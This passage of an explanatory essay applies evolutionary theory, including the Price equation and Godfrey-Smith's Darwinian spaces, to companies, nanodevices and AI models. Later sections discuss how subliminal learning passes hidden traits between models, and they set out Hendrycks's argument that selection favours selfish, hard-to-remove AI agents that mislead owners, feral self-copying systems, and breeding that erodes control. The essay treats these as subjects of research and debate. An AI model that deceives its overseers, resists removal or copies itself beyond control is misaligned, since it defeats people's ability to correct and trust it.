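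Yudkowsky used the simplest version of the Price equation, which has only the selection term, and treated everything else as a correction. In the full equation, most of what he described in companies belongs to the transmission term. His conclusion that companies don't evolve therefore means that selection explains little about them, even though they may change a great deal.

#### Nanodevices

The nanodevices are imaginary molecule-sized machines that build copies of themselves. They would copy their instructions as accurately as a computer copies a file, for thousands of generations, so one might expect them to be ideal material for evolution. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, had proposed that designers encrypt the instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble the whole decrypted text.

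In von Neumann's automaton, a random change to the description of the extra device, D, passes to all later generations. If the description is encrypted, the same change turns all of it into nonsense, and the constructor can build nothing from it. Errors in assembling a device's body are not inherited in either design. Accidents therefore produce either a normal lineage or none, leaving no heritable variants for selection to act on.

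An assembly error might still reproduce itself without any change to the instructions, as the misfolded proteins called prions do. Yudkowsky imagines a robot arm that fails to pick up one carbon atom and so builds another arm with the same fault. The fault might even let the device copy itself every 999.99999 seconds, while the others need 1,000.

This advantage is far too small to matter. If both types multiplied without limit, the ratio of faulty devices to normal ones would take about 3,200 years to double, but the devices would run out of material long before then. If each weighs a trillionth of a gram, roughly as much as a bacterium, a single device and its copies would reach the mass of the Earth after about 132 doublings. At 1,000 seconds per doubling, this would take a day and a half, and the ratio would rise by about one part in a million in that time.

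After that nothing would evolve, because old devices would not die and make room for new ones. Yudkowsky thought that less than one more generation might pass before the Sun died. He found this the most frightening thing about such devices, since they could consume everything without ever becoming anything more interesting.

### Replies from Yudkowsky's readers

Several readers of Yudkowsky's essay thought a weaker kind of evolution was still a concern. One imagined devices with a circuit that stops them copying at a set point, where a single mutation that broke the circuit would produce a line that never stopped. This takes only one step of selection and creates no new complexity, but it could be disastrous. Similarly, a rare type of space colonist that used up resources recklessly could come to dominate the frontier without becoming more sophisticated.

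Another reader used the textbook definition of evolution, a change in the heritable characteristics of a population over time. Companies pass employees, methods, documents and computer programs to other companies, and the frequency of each changes from year to year. By that definition companies evolve, and much of what they pass on is digital. Others, following a book by Eric Beinhocker, suggested that the unit of selection might be the business plan, though one reader doubted that people copy business plans very accurately.

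These replies leave Yudkowsky's conclusion about complex adaptations intact, but they show that the seven conditions are the wrong test for some purposes. Judging whether a safety feature will survive, for example, requires considering only a single mutation and whether it spreads, not all seven conditions that selection would need to design an eye.

The discussion of encryption matters more for artefacts that redesign themselves. One reader called encryption a competitive handicap, because a device would have to keep decrypting its instructions and could never adapt to a new threat. Another asked why a simple checksum wouldn't be enough. A checksum is a short number calculated from the instructions, and it changes if they change. The answer was that a mutation might disable the check and leave a device that still worked. But if a mutation disables the decryption, the device can't read its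 instructions.

Encryption only prevents accidental changes, however. A program that can decrypt its instructions, edit them and encrypt the result can produce any number of working variants. According to another comment, some computer viruses already encrypted their code to escape detection and, by design, altered it after decryption. A manufacturer could give devices a key that decrypts but can't encrypt, but a device that designs its successor could still design one without the encryption.

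### A system without rivals

Yudkowsky's nanodevices stop evolving once they have filled the planet. A single system with no rivals would never undergo natural selection, because there would be nothing else for selection to favour. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed this possibility in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He worried that competition among future minds, including digital ones, would eliminate whatever didn't help them compete, such as humour, play and art. He thought that preventing this would require controlling evolution, and that only a "singleton" could do so. This was his term for a world order with one independent decision-making power at the top, for example a world government.

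Suppose the singleton is a program that runs on all the world's computers and rewrites itself every month. It could be unrecognisable after ten years, but every change would belong to the transmission term of the Price equation, as with any single line of successors. The same would be true of a million copies that all updated on the same night, because no copy would leave more successors than another.

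This counts against Metzger's prediction, because change would continue after natural selection had ended. It also means that no competitor would take over if the program made a mistake. A badly run company loses its customers to a better one, but if the program adopts a bad design or a bad target, only the program itself or the people who live with it can notice and correct the problem. The program could fail completely, but its failure would not improve a later system.

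The program could use selection to choose its own successor. Suppose it writes fifty candidates each month, tests them all and installs the one with the best score. The candidates are a population under selection. This resembles breeding, except that the program makes the choice instead of a breeder, so a flaw in its test will affect the choice every month.

Selection could also arise by accident inside a system without rivals. A subprogram that got itself copied onto more machines than its work justified would have a reproductive advantage over other subprograms, even if it damaged the whole system, as cancer cells do in animals. Whether such a system is free of natural selection therefore depends on how well it controls its own parts.

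### Godfrey-Smith's Darwinian spaces

Whether companies, nanodevices or temes evolve depends partly on how strictly one defines evolution. Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book treats the question as a matter of degree. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, explains that short recipes like Lewontin's must both cover every real case of natural selection and describe a mechanism that is easy to understand. Godfrey-Smith gave up trying to do both with one recipe and instead places each population in an imaginary space whose axes are the properties that matter to selection. Populations in one corner, which he calls paradigm cases, can evolve new and complicated structures, while others barely count as evolving.

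The cells of a worker ant show why this is useful. They divide and vary a little, and daughter cells resemble their parents, so they satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but they will never evolve into anything very different.

Godfrey-Smith proposed five properties and said that the list was obviously incomplete:

- **Fidelity (H)** is how closely offspring resemble their parents. If it is too low, errors destroy improvements faster than selection can accumulate them.
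- **Variation (V)** is how many differences there are for selection to act on.
- **Competition (α)** is how far one individual's success in reproducing reduces the prospects of others.
- **Smoothness (C)** is whether small changes in an individual make only small differences to its fitness. On a rough landscape a population gets stuck, because the steps towards a better design are worse than the design it already has.
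- **Dependence on intrinsic features (S)** is how far success depends on what an individual is like, as opposed to where it happens to be or whether lightning strikes it. If S is very low, change is mostly a matter of luck.

These are difficult to measure, and Godfrey-Smith suggested scoring them only as high, intermediate or low. On that scale, three very different populations might look like this:

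| Property | Bacteria in a flask | Versions of a folk tale | Versions of a self-redesigning program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | High | Intermediate | High for copies, possibly low for redesigned successors |
| Variation | High | High | Anything from none to high |
| Competition | High | Intermediate | Anything from none to high |
| Smoothness | Fairly high | Intermediate | Low for random changes, higher for designed ones |
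| Intrinsic features | High | Intermediate | Depends on who allocates the computers |

Bacteria come close to a paradigm case of evolution by natural selection. They copy DNA accurately, and a large population contains many mutants. All the cells in a flask feed on the same broth, so if one can digest something its neighbours can't, its success is due to its own chemistry.

The folk tale is an intermediate case. Listeners keep the plot but change the wording, so fidelity is moderate. Tales compete for listeners' time, but people can learn a new tale without forgetting an old one. Changing the colour of the heroine's cloak hardly affects how often people tell the story, but changing the ending may ruin it. A dull tale can also spread because a gifted storyteller happens to know it.

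The program's position depends on how it is run. With one version at a time, variation and competition are both zero. If a hundred versions share a limited supply of computing, both can be high. If the versions run on separate machines with separate budgets, they may hardly compete, however much they differ. Sterelny makes a similar point about trees. Each tree in a large forest competes with its neighbours, and they compete with theirs, but two trees a kilometre apart have almost no effect on each other. A single number for competition doesn't distinguish such a network from a flask in which everything competes with everything else.

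Smoothness is a worse problem. O'Connor imagines one population whose fitness landscape is moderately smooth everywhere and another whose landscape is half flat and half very rough. The two could have the same average score but would evolve differently. Ordinary software is much like her second case. Changing a comment has no effect because the computer ignores it, while changing one character of an instruction may stop the program from running. A score of "intermediate" would hide both facts. A program that understands its own code can change ten instructions together and avoid the broken versions in between, so the relevant landscape is the one its designs can reach.

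Godfrey-Smith contrasts intrinsic features mainly with location. Possums born in a good part of the forest may leave more offspring there, and the offspring inherit the good location. The population then shifts towards better places, but the possums themselves needn't improve. Similarly, a version of a program could spread because a rich company adopted it early, in which case its success would be weak evidence of good design.

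Sterelny doubts that the line between intrinsic features and circumstances is clear. A rat's food preferences depend on its genes, its mother and its early experience, so it isn't obvious whether they count as intrinsic. The same question arises for a program whose abilities depend on the tools and data its owner has connected it to.

### Dennett on culture and design

Populations can also move through the space. When single cells joined to form animals, their descendants became less Darwinian in their own right, a process Godfrey-Smith calls "de-Darwinizing". A body cell's chance of leaving descendants in the next generation of animals depends mainly on whether it is in the line that produces eggs or sperm, and very little on its own traits. Competition among cells also fell, except in cancer.

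In a talk, *The De-Darwinizing of Cultural Change*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2013) applied the idea to culture, arguing that human culture began as a thoroughly Darwinian process and has become less so. He places early culture in one corner of a cube, where people understood little of what they did, searched widely by trial and error, and produced order only locally. His main example is words. Nobody designed the first languages. A child hears a new word first as a mere sound, then as a familiar sound in a familiar setting, and after a few more times tries to say it. Dennett cites Deb Roy's recordings of Roy's own son, who heard a word about five times on average before trying to say it.

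Dennett puts Turing, Gaudí, Einstein and Picasso in the opposite corner. Turing's computer is the clearest case of top-down design, since nobody would have paid for it without drawings and some proof that it could work. Picasso claimed that he found things without searching for them. Dennett calls this a brilliant brag and says it isn't true of anybody. He thinks most of life happens between the corners. For example, a chess player makes a good move, realises only later how good it was, and then produces a reason for it.

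Dennett's three measures (understanding, the breadth of the search and how far the order extends) are not among Godfrey-Smith's five properties, and deliberate design need not lower any of those five. Suppose engineers at twenty firms carefully design telephones, and each firm bases its next model on whatever sold best. Variation, competition and fidelity can all be high, and sales may depend mostly on the telephones themselves. Dennett would call this less Darwinian than the spread of words because the engineers understand what they are doing. In the Price equation, their understanding increases the transmission term without reducing the selection term.

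In his earlier review, Dennett gave a different reason why parts of culture might become less Darwinian. Ideas can become organised into theories and religions, as cells are organised into bodies, so that each idea's fate depends on the others. This reason is closer to what Godfrey-Smith meant, and it would apply to a program whose parts no longer spread separately, whether or not anyone designed them deliberately.

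Dennett developed the argument in a later book. *Panmemetics?* (2019), a post on a blog about memetics, quotes the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who contrasts Dennett's argument with Blackmore's view. In Dennett's account, blind evolution produced the first memes, but many later became domesticated. Boudry proposed the name "panmemetics" for the kind of theory Blackmore holds. He and Simon Friederich have since used Darwinian spaces to discuss artificial intelligence.

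A self-redesigning program could belong near either of Dennett's corners. If it makes thousands of random edits and keeps those that pass a test, it changes much as early language did, though far faster. If it finds the cause of a fault and works out a repair, its work is closer to Turing's. One program may do both, and if Dennett is right about Picasso, even its best repairs will involve some failed attempts. Researchers could use a log of those attempts to measure how much of the work was search.

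## Language models as learners and teachers, 2022 to 2026

Since Blackmore wrote about temes in 2010, programs have begun to write text, generate pictures and select which posts people see. Researchers who had studied how people learn from one another started to include machines in their experiments. Many of these machines were language models, which learn from huge collections of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write text.

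### Machine culture

*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines machine culture as culture that machines mediate or generate. Henrich, whose model explained how a population can lose a skill, is one of its fifteen authors. The paper sorts the effects of machines under variation, transmission and selection, and the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses the same headings.

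A good example of variation comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and it estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would have played one of its moves. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and instead played itself 4.9 million times in three days. The quality of professional human play had barely changed between 1950 and 2016, but then it rose sharply. Players copied AlphaGo, and they also began to make moves that neither earlier players nor the program had made.

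Chatbots transmit knowledge by storing it like a book and answering questions like a teacher, which could slow the loss of skills and languages. But language models work poorly in languages with little text, so people who let a model correct their writing may lose whatever the model can't reproduce.

Algorithms select what people see, and X's algorithm for suggesting accounts to follow mostly helped accounts that were already popular. People also select among machines when they pick one chatbot over another or rate a model's answers during its training.

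In most of these cases, the things that evolve are human games, languages and habits, and the machine is a new kind of teacher or librarian. Brinkmann and colleagues discuss machines that learn from other machines' output, but mainly as a danger to cultural variety. They compare people's changing demands on machines to the demands that led from wooden carriage wheels to rubber tyres. A machine that designs its successor would combine the roles of supplying variants, passing them on and choosing among them.

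### Whether people keep what machines discover

The history of Go can't show whether players would have kept the new moves without the programs, because the programs never went away. In an experiment, researchers can remove the machine and observe what people still do several generations later.

*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) studied transmission between people and an algorithm in an experiment with 177 participants. They had 15 seconds to choose a path of eight moves through a network of six nodes joined by arrows, each worth 140, 20, −20 or −100 points. People tend to stop considering a path once they come to a large loss, even if it leads to larger gains. The researchers therefore wrote an algorithm with the opposite tendency and tuned it to score about as well as a person.

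Players formed chains of eight, and each watched the previous player's path before entering their own. The researchers ran two chains on each of 800 networks, one with only people and one with the algorithm as the second player. They didn't tell participants whether the previous player was human.

On networks where avoiding large losses lowers the score, people who came straight after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than people in all-human chains. The next person's advantage was about 13 points, which could have been chance, and later players had none. People copied roughly 17% fewer moves from the algorithm than from a human solution with the same score. They didn't know which solutions came from a machine, so prejudice against machines doesn't explain the difference. They also copied less from human solutions that included large losses. Sperber would have expected learners to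 rebuild the path in a form that suited them and drop the unusual part, as they did here.

In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) divided 1,155 people into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines that had learned the task by trial and error.

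The task was again a network, this time with ten moves. A player who always took the safe gain could earn at most 2,000 points, while one who first accepted three losses of 50 reached moves worth 400 each and could earn 2,650. Later players saw the average scores of five people or machines from the previous generation, chose one player, and studied that player's solutions to four networks. They then played new networks, so they had to learn the strategy rather than memorise a path.

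Of the 600 people in all-human populations, one discovered the strategy and four others learned it from that person. In the 15 populations with machines, 90% of the first learners chose a machine as their teacher. The strategy spread to at least one person in each of these populations, and nine populations kept it to the end. Between 30% and 50% of players in these populations also described the strategy in writing, although later players would never see their descriptions, so at least some of them understood it and weren't merely imitating.

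The two experiments differ in too many ways to show by themselves why one strategy lasted and the other didn't. A simulation by Brinkmann and colleagues suggests that the choice of teacher mattered. Adding machines helped the population find and keep a difficult strategy when simulated learners copied the best of five players, but not when they copied one of the five at random.

Having several learners in each generation also helps a strategy survive. If only one player knows the strategy, and anyone who studies this player's solutions has a 30% chance of picking it up, a chain with one learner per generation loses it 70% of the time. If eight learners each see five of the eight earlier players and copy the best, each has about a 19% chance of acquiring the strategy. It is lost only if all eight fail, which also happens about 19% of the time. Henrich and Boyd had made much the same point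 in their reply to Sperber.

The researchers concluded that a machine's discovery will last if people are unlikely to find it alone, can learn it, and can see that it works. In pilot experiments, people found the simpler strategies without help and could not pass on strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves. Outside the experiments, people use the protein shapes predicted by the program AlphaFold but haven't learned to make such predictions themselves.

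The researchers had deliberately looked for a final task that fell between these extremes, so the study shows that people can keep a machine's discovery, but not how often they will. It appeared in a journal in August 2026 as *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release, *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026), announced the beginning of an "age of machine culture", but fifteen small groups playing for points are not enough evidence for that claim. People may also resist a teacher they know to be a machine. In a seminar abstract, *Algorithm-augmented cumulative cultural evolution*, Maria Pykälä reported that participants were biased against copying an algorithm, which limited how far its solutions spread.

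### Chains of language models

Researchers can also study transmission without people by having a language model pass a text to another copy of itself. Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield did this with ChatGPT in 2023, using stories from earlier psychology experiments on people. The model favoured much the same material as people do, including threats, social information and details that fit gender stereotypes.

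Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran longer chains to test for cultural attraction, the drift of repeated reconstructions toward the same few forms. Each chain began with a model receiving a human-written text and an instruction to rephrase it without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. A fresh copy of the model then received the result with the same instruction, and so on for 50 steps. They ran five chains for every combination of 20 texts, three instructions and six models, or 1,800 in total. At each step, software measured the text's length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity (rudeness or disrespect).

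To find attractors, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line through the starting and final values of each property:

final value = I + s × starting value

The slope, s, is the fraction of the difference between two starting texts that remains after the chain. The strength of the attractor is defined as 1 − s. Its position is I/(1 − s), where I is the intercept, and this is the value that a further chain would leave unchanged.

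For example, if texts that begin with a positivity of 0.8 end at 0.5, and texts that begin at −0.4 end at 0.2, the difference shrinks from 1.2 to 0.3, so the slope is 0.25. The strength is then 0.75 and the attractor is at 0.4. Another 50 steps would bring the two groups to about 0.43 and 0.35.

Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor in this sense. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and almost all texts soon had toxicity close to zero. Some attractors depended on the model. For instance, texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini. The first step did not reliably predict later ones. When told to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B wrote less toxic texts than Llama3-8B at first, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's were much less toxic.

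The measure of strength shows how little a chain's final value depends on its starting value, but not whether different chains end up in the same place. If a model ignored its input and wrote about something random each time, s would be zero and the strength would be 1, although the final texts had nothing in common. The spread of final values therefore matters too. For toxicity, the spread was very narrow, which is good evidence of attraction. For positivity, the two Llama models produced two separate peaks, which a single straight line can't represent.

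Sperber's account therefore describes these chains better than copying does for open-ended writing. Rephrasing is closer to copying, and texts largely kept their positivity through 50 rounds of it. But the four measures capture little of a text's content, since a recipe and a ghost story can have the same length and tone.

Training appears to determine where the attractors are. Perez and colleagues compared two models before and after the final training that teaches them to follow instructions. They found that this training moved the attractors for length and difficulty and strengthened the one for toxicity. All six models in the main experiment date from 2024 or earlier, so current models, which were trained differently, may have attractors elsewhere.

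Reconstruction can also build structure that wasn't in the original. *Searching for Structure* (2024) describes six chains of eight generations in which language models learned an invented language for objects that varied in shape, colour and number. The first generation received random words, and later ones learned only part of the language and had to work out the rest. In one language printed in the paper, nearly all the words for a single object end in "su", and words for two objects end in "pepi". A model that learns this pattern can produce words it has never seen, so the language can survive even though no generation passes on all of it. Some words remain ambiguous, such as "wipisu", which refers to three different kinds of object.

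### Training on model output

In the telephone game, the text changes but the model doesn't. When developers train a new model on text that older models wrote, the learner changes too. People have no close equivalent, because nobody's mind comes entirely from what earlier people wrote.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the decline in performance when developers use more and more machine-made data to train each new generation of models. Rare things disappear first. If one recipe in a hundred uses rye and a model is trained on a random sample of 100 recipes, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no rye. A model trained on no rye recipes may never write one, in which case later models trained only on its output won't either.

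Quantities lose variety in the same way. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) recounts a result for the simplest case, in which each "model" is a bell curve fitted to numbers drawn from the previous curve. The variance, which measures how spread out the numbers are, eventually falls to zero. If each curve is fitted to n numbers by the standard method, the expected variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/n in each generation. When n is 100, on average about 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500.

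These changes can happen by chance, without a preference for common recipes or a tendency to simplify. Biologists call this drift. The equations for guided variation and biased transmission leave it out because they describe populations large enough for chance effects to average out. A Price equation for the average can also fail to show drift, because variety can disappear without the average moving in any particular direction.

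*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse no longer occurred when developers kept the real data and added each model's output to it, instead of replacing the old data with the new.

An even simpler model shows why. Suppose that it learns only the average of its data, and that each generation produces a new batch of the same size, equally spread out. If each batch replaces the one before, every generation adds a full new sampling error to those it inherited. After 100 generations the expected squared error is 100 times what it was after the first. If the batches accumulate, the new error in batch k moves the average by only 1/k as much, because there are k − 1 older batches to dilute it. The expected squared error is then

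1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

times that of the first model, and this sum never exceeds 1.65.

However, the sum is always more than 1 after the first generation. On average, the first model, which learned only from real data, is the best in the series, and the machine-made batches add only noise. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a similar finding that accumulated data in general can leave the final model worse than one that learned from real data alone.

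Researchers still disagree about how well accumulation protects against collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* mentions one result in which collapse persists even with a mixture of real and machine-made data, and an argument that accumulation only delays it. Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* distinguishes four phenomena that researchers had studied, including errors that grow without limit and output that shrinks to a few forms. In the example of the average, accumulation stops errors from growing without limit, but collapse still occurs if every loss of accuracy counts as collapse.

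Papers agree more about the effect of new real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which adding it in every generation prevents collapse, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* cites a proof that the share of real data has to stay high enough. Real data can expose errors a model inherits from its predecessor, much as a flat loaf shows a baker that an inherited rising time is wrong. If developers let a model write all the training data for its successor, the successor lacks this check unless they supply another, such as tests that the model didn't write.

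### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a stranger way for one model to affect another, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the method. For example, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then train a "student" model on the teacher's numbers, which contain no mention of cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes chooses cats.

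Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student started from the same underlying model, but generally not when they started from different ones. So the numbers affect the student because its internal settings are arranged like the teacher's, not because the numbers contain a message about cats that any reader could learn to decode.

A toy model with two adjustable settings, a and b, shows how this can happen. It answers number questions with a + b and the question about animals with b, where a higher value means a stronger liking for cats. In the original model, both settings are 0. The teacher is a copy with b raised to 1, so it answers number questions with 1.

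| | Settings before training | Settings after training on the teacher's numbers | Liking for cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student with the teacher's starting point | a = 0, b = 0 | a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | Rises from 0 to 0.5 |
| Student with another starting point | a = 2, b = 0 | a = 1.5, b = −0.5 | Falls from 0 to −0.5 |

Training adjusts a and b equally until each student's number answer is also 1. Both students now match the teacher on numbers, but only the one that shared the teacher's starting point has moved towards the teacher's preference in animals. The toy model doesn't show how large this effect would be in a real model, which has billions of settings.

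In all the earlier models of social learning, a learner acquires a trait by observing it, however badly. Bakers can prefer a recipe only if they can see what it is, so biased transmission can't act on a trait that doesn't show in the data. Removing every mention of cats from the training data would remove nothing that carries the trait. The student still comes to resemble its teacher, which is all that Lewontin's condition for inheritance requires.

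Like Sperber's argument about pupils who already think like their teachers, subliminal learning requires the student and teacher to be alike, but here the student acquires a trait it lacked before. A developer who trains a successor from the same starting model, on text that the current model wrote, might therefore pass on traits that nobody can find by reading the text.

Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. Others have reproduced it with a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, but *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs less computing power because it trains a small set of added settings and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. If that is right, the effect may depend more on how developers train the student than on what the teacher wrote. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed the effect reliably, but the paper concentrates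 on openly available models because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning procedure.

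## Natural selection or breeding, 2023 to 2026

A company that trains a new language model decides whether to release it, and customers decide whether to use it. Those decisions determine which models become the basis for later ones. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether this process is natural selection, which tends to produce animals that look after themselves, or breeding, which can produce docile animals such as the golden retriever.

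### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued for natural selection. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and his argument has roughly these steps:

1. AI agents will meet Lewontin's conditions. Many different agents will exist, new ones will resemble earlier ones, and some will spread more than others.
2. Competition between companies and between countries leads people to hand decisions to AI agents and to check them less. People's intentions therefore have less and less influence on which agents spread.
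3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, which increases an individual's own spread, often at the expense of others.
4. Selection favours altruism only in special circumstances, for example among relatives or where favours are returned, and these are unlikely to protect people from AI.
5. The most influential AI agents will therefore probably be selfish, and people could lose control of agents more capable than themselves.

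The first step is the easiest to accept. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers, which spread when people download them. Microsoft issued the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022 and moved to a browser built on the same technology as its rival, Google Chrome. New AI systems can resemble old ones without being copies, because developers who train a model from scratch still reuse earlier designs, data and training environments.

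Hendrycks is right that any resemblance above zero is enough for selection to occur, but weak resemblance limits the effects, as it did among Yudkowsky's companies. Suppose that, because of selection, the agents developers build on are on average one unit more selfish than the rest of their generation. Developers then correct part of this, so that each successor keeps a fraction r of its parent's selfishness. Average selfishness settles at r/(1 − r), which is 9 units if successors keep 90%, 1 unit if they keep 50%, and about 0.1 units if they keep 10%. It grows without limit only if developers correct nothing.

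For the second step, Hendrycks imagines companies that give their agents a goal and some constraints. A careless company might replace "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent has more options, so it will sometimes get better results, and rivals will feel pressure to do the same. Hendrycks also notes that engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, whereas language models have abilities that their developers neither planned nor fully understand. This change shows that people preferred performance to transparency, but they may still have been free to choose otherwise.

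The third step depends on what "selfish" means. Hendrycks applies the word to behaviour, regardless of intention, and says that an AI system that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly. By that standard, power looms would count as selfish towards the weavers they replaced. The definition makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming, since a machine can put people out of work without deceiving anyone or resisting shutdown.

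Hendrycks has a better argument about the traits that would be alarming. If one agent is easy to switch off and another is so tied into a company's daily work that removing it would be expensive, the company will more often keep the second. This favours agents that are hard to remove, even if nobody wants such agents and the agents have no desires of their own.

### Cowen's request for a model

In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80%, had offered only verbal arguments when evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models. Cowen wanted a model with two assumptions that he considered very basic.

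The first was that people will, at least for a while, copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they had preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Cowen doubted that most of us want ruthless assistants. The second was that people can use what economists call principal-agent contracts. For example, an employer who can't watch an employee all day can still pay by results. If AI agents shirked completely under such contracts, people would stop investing in them, which is also a form of selection.

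A very small model shows what the two men disagree about. Suppose each restrained agent leaves one copy per generation. A ruthless agent gets better results and so earns a fraction b more copies, but owners catch and withdraw a fraction d of ruthless agents before they are copied. A ruthless agent's fitness is then (1 + b)(1 − d), and ruthless agents spread only if

d < b/(1 + b)

If ruthlessness brings an agent 5% more copies, owners can reduce the share of ruthless agents by catching just over 4.8% of them in each generation. If it doubles the number of copies, owners have to catch more than half. Hendrycks in effect expects the copying advantage to rise as agents take on more important work, and the share caught to fall as agents become more capable. Cowen suspects that the advantage is small or even negative, because customers don't like ruthlessness. Neither offered an estimate.

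The model also suggests a weakness in Cowen's first assumption. Customers will withdraw an agent that cheats them, but they may not mind one that cheats somebody else, so d could be high for some kinds of ruthlessness and almost zero for others. Contracts have a similar limitation, since they reward only results the employer can measure.

More elaborate evolutionary models have since appeared. Lo and Zhao, for example, distinguish between selection among existing models, learned improvements that later models inherit, and agents' own decisions about where to search for improvements.

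### Boudry and Friederich on breeding

In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions don't specify what does the selecting, so both dog breeding and evolution in the wild satisfy them. Hendrycks needs only this broad sense for his first step, but his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from the wild, where nobody chooses which organisms breed.

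Breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people, or at least not bred from them, and over many generations dogs became unusually meek. Boudry and Friederich conclude that selection can favour unselfishness if the people doing the selecting want it.

They call breeding domestication, and they test for it by asking who controls reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. AI systems have so far been fully domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-5, for example, did not emerge from competition in the wild among varied copies that GPT-4 made of itself.

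Domestication does not guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the outcome depends on what the breeders want.

Boudry and Friederich also use Godfrey-Smith's Darwinian spaces to argue that AI development is far from a typical case of natural selection. Engineers make large, planned changes, and companies borrow so much from one another that lines of descent become tangled. But these features affect how designs arise and spread more than whom the designs benefit, and Boudry and Friederich themselves consider the choice of survivors more important than the source of variation.

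#### Competition and safety

Hendrycks could answer that competition forces breeders to want the wrong things. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, although critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

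Boudry and Friederich admit that this happened because customers, regulators and courts penalized dangerous technology, and that AI may be harder to regulate. AI has far more uses than a reactor, so it can fail in more ways, and engineers don't fully understand how it works. They point out that breeders didn't understand heredity either, and some of the potatoes they bred turned out to be poisonous.

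A plane crash is public and kills the airline's own customers, so passengers and regulators soon learn which airlines are dangerous. But an AI agent that misleads its owner may leave no evidence, so the fraction d in the model above could be much smaller for AI than for airlines.

#### What they concede about feral systems

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems went feral, copying themselves without supervision, varying, and competing for computing time and money, the selfish ones would have an advantage and pose a grave danger. This could happen by accident or because somebody set up such a contest on purpose.

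Boudry and Friederich doubt that a feral system that redesigns itself would undergo blind selection at all, because a system with foresight would plan its own changes rather than leave them to chance. But planning within each lineage doesn't prevent selection between lineages. If twenty such systems plan their successors and compete for the same computers, those whose plans include taking more computers will still leave more successors. Selection would stop only if one system controlled the rest, as in Bostrom's singleton, or if they all agreed not to compete.

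### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels wrote about evolvable AI in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, defines this as AI systems "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". The three researchers regard evolvable AI as a possible major transition in evolution.

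The three authors distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. Tierra, Ray's world of self-copying programs, is one of their examples of an ecosystem. Boudry and Friederich had drawn almost the same distinction, but the three authors don't find breeding reassuring.

According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release on the paper from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, farmers selected animals and plants for traits that had no effect on whether people could control them. A cow bred to give more milk, for example, is no harder to control. But developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control other species. Breeding AI systems could therefore erode developers' control over them, even if every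 choice is deliberate.

The same paper made two further objections to Boudry and Friederich. First, when a company publishes a model for anyone to download, copying and altering it costs little, and hobbyists, customers and competitors all take part in selection. Second, even if the company selects for docility, a website may later select for whatever keeps people clicking, and a criminal may select for whatever gets past a filter.

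Boudry replied on his blog in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. Quillette published a magazine version in May, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and PNAS published a condensed one in July, *Domesticated, not feral*. He argued that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers with different preferences produced the crops of the Middle Ages without a central programme. If people want different things from AI, their choices should pull it in different directions, which makes it less likely that all AI will become selfish. An AI system that someone selects for keeping people hooked is harmful in the way that a cigarette is, because a person wanted it to be addictive.

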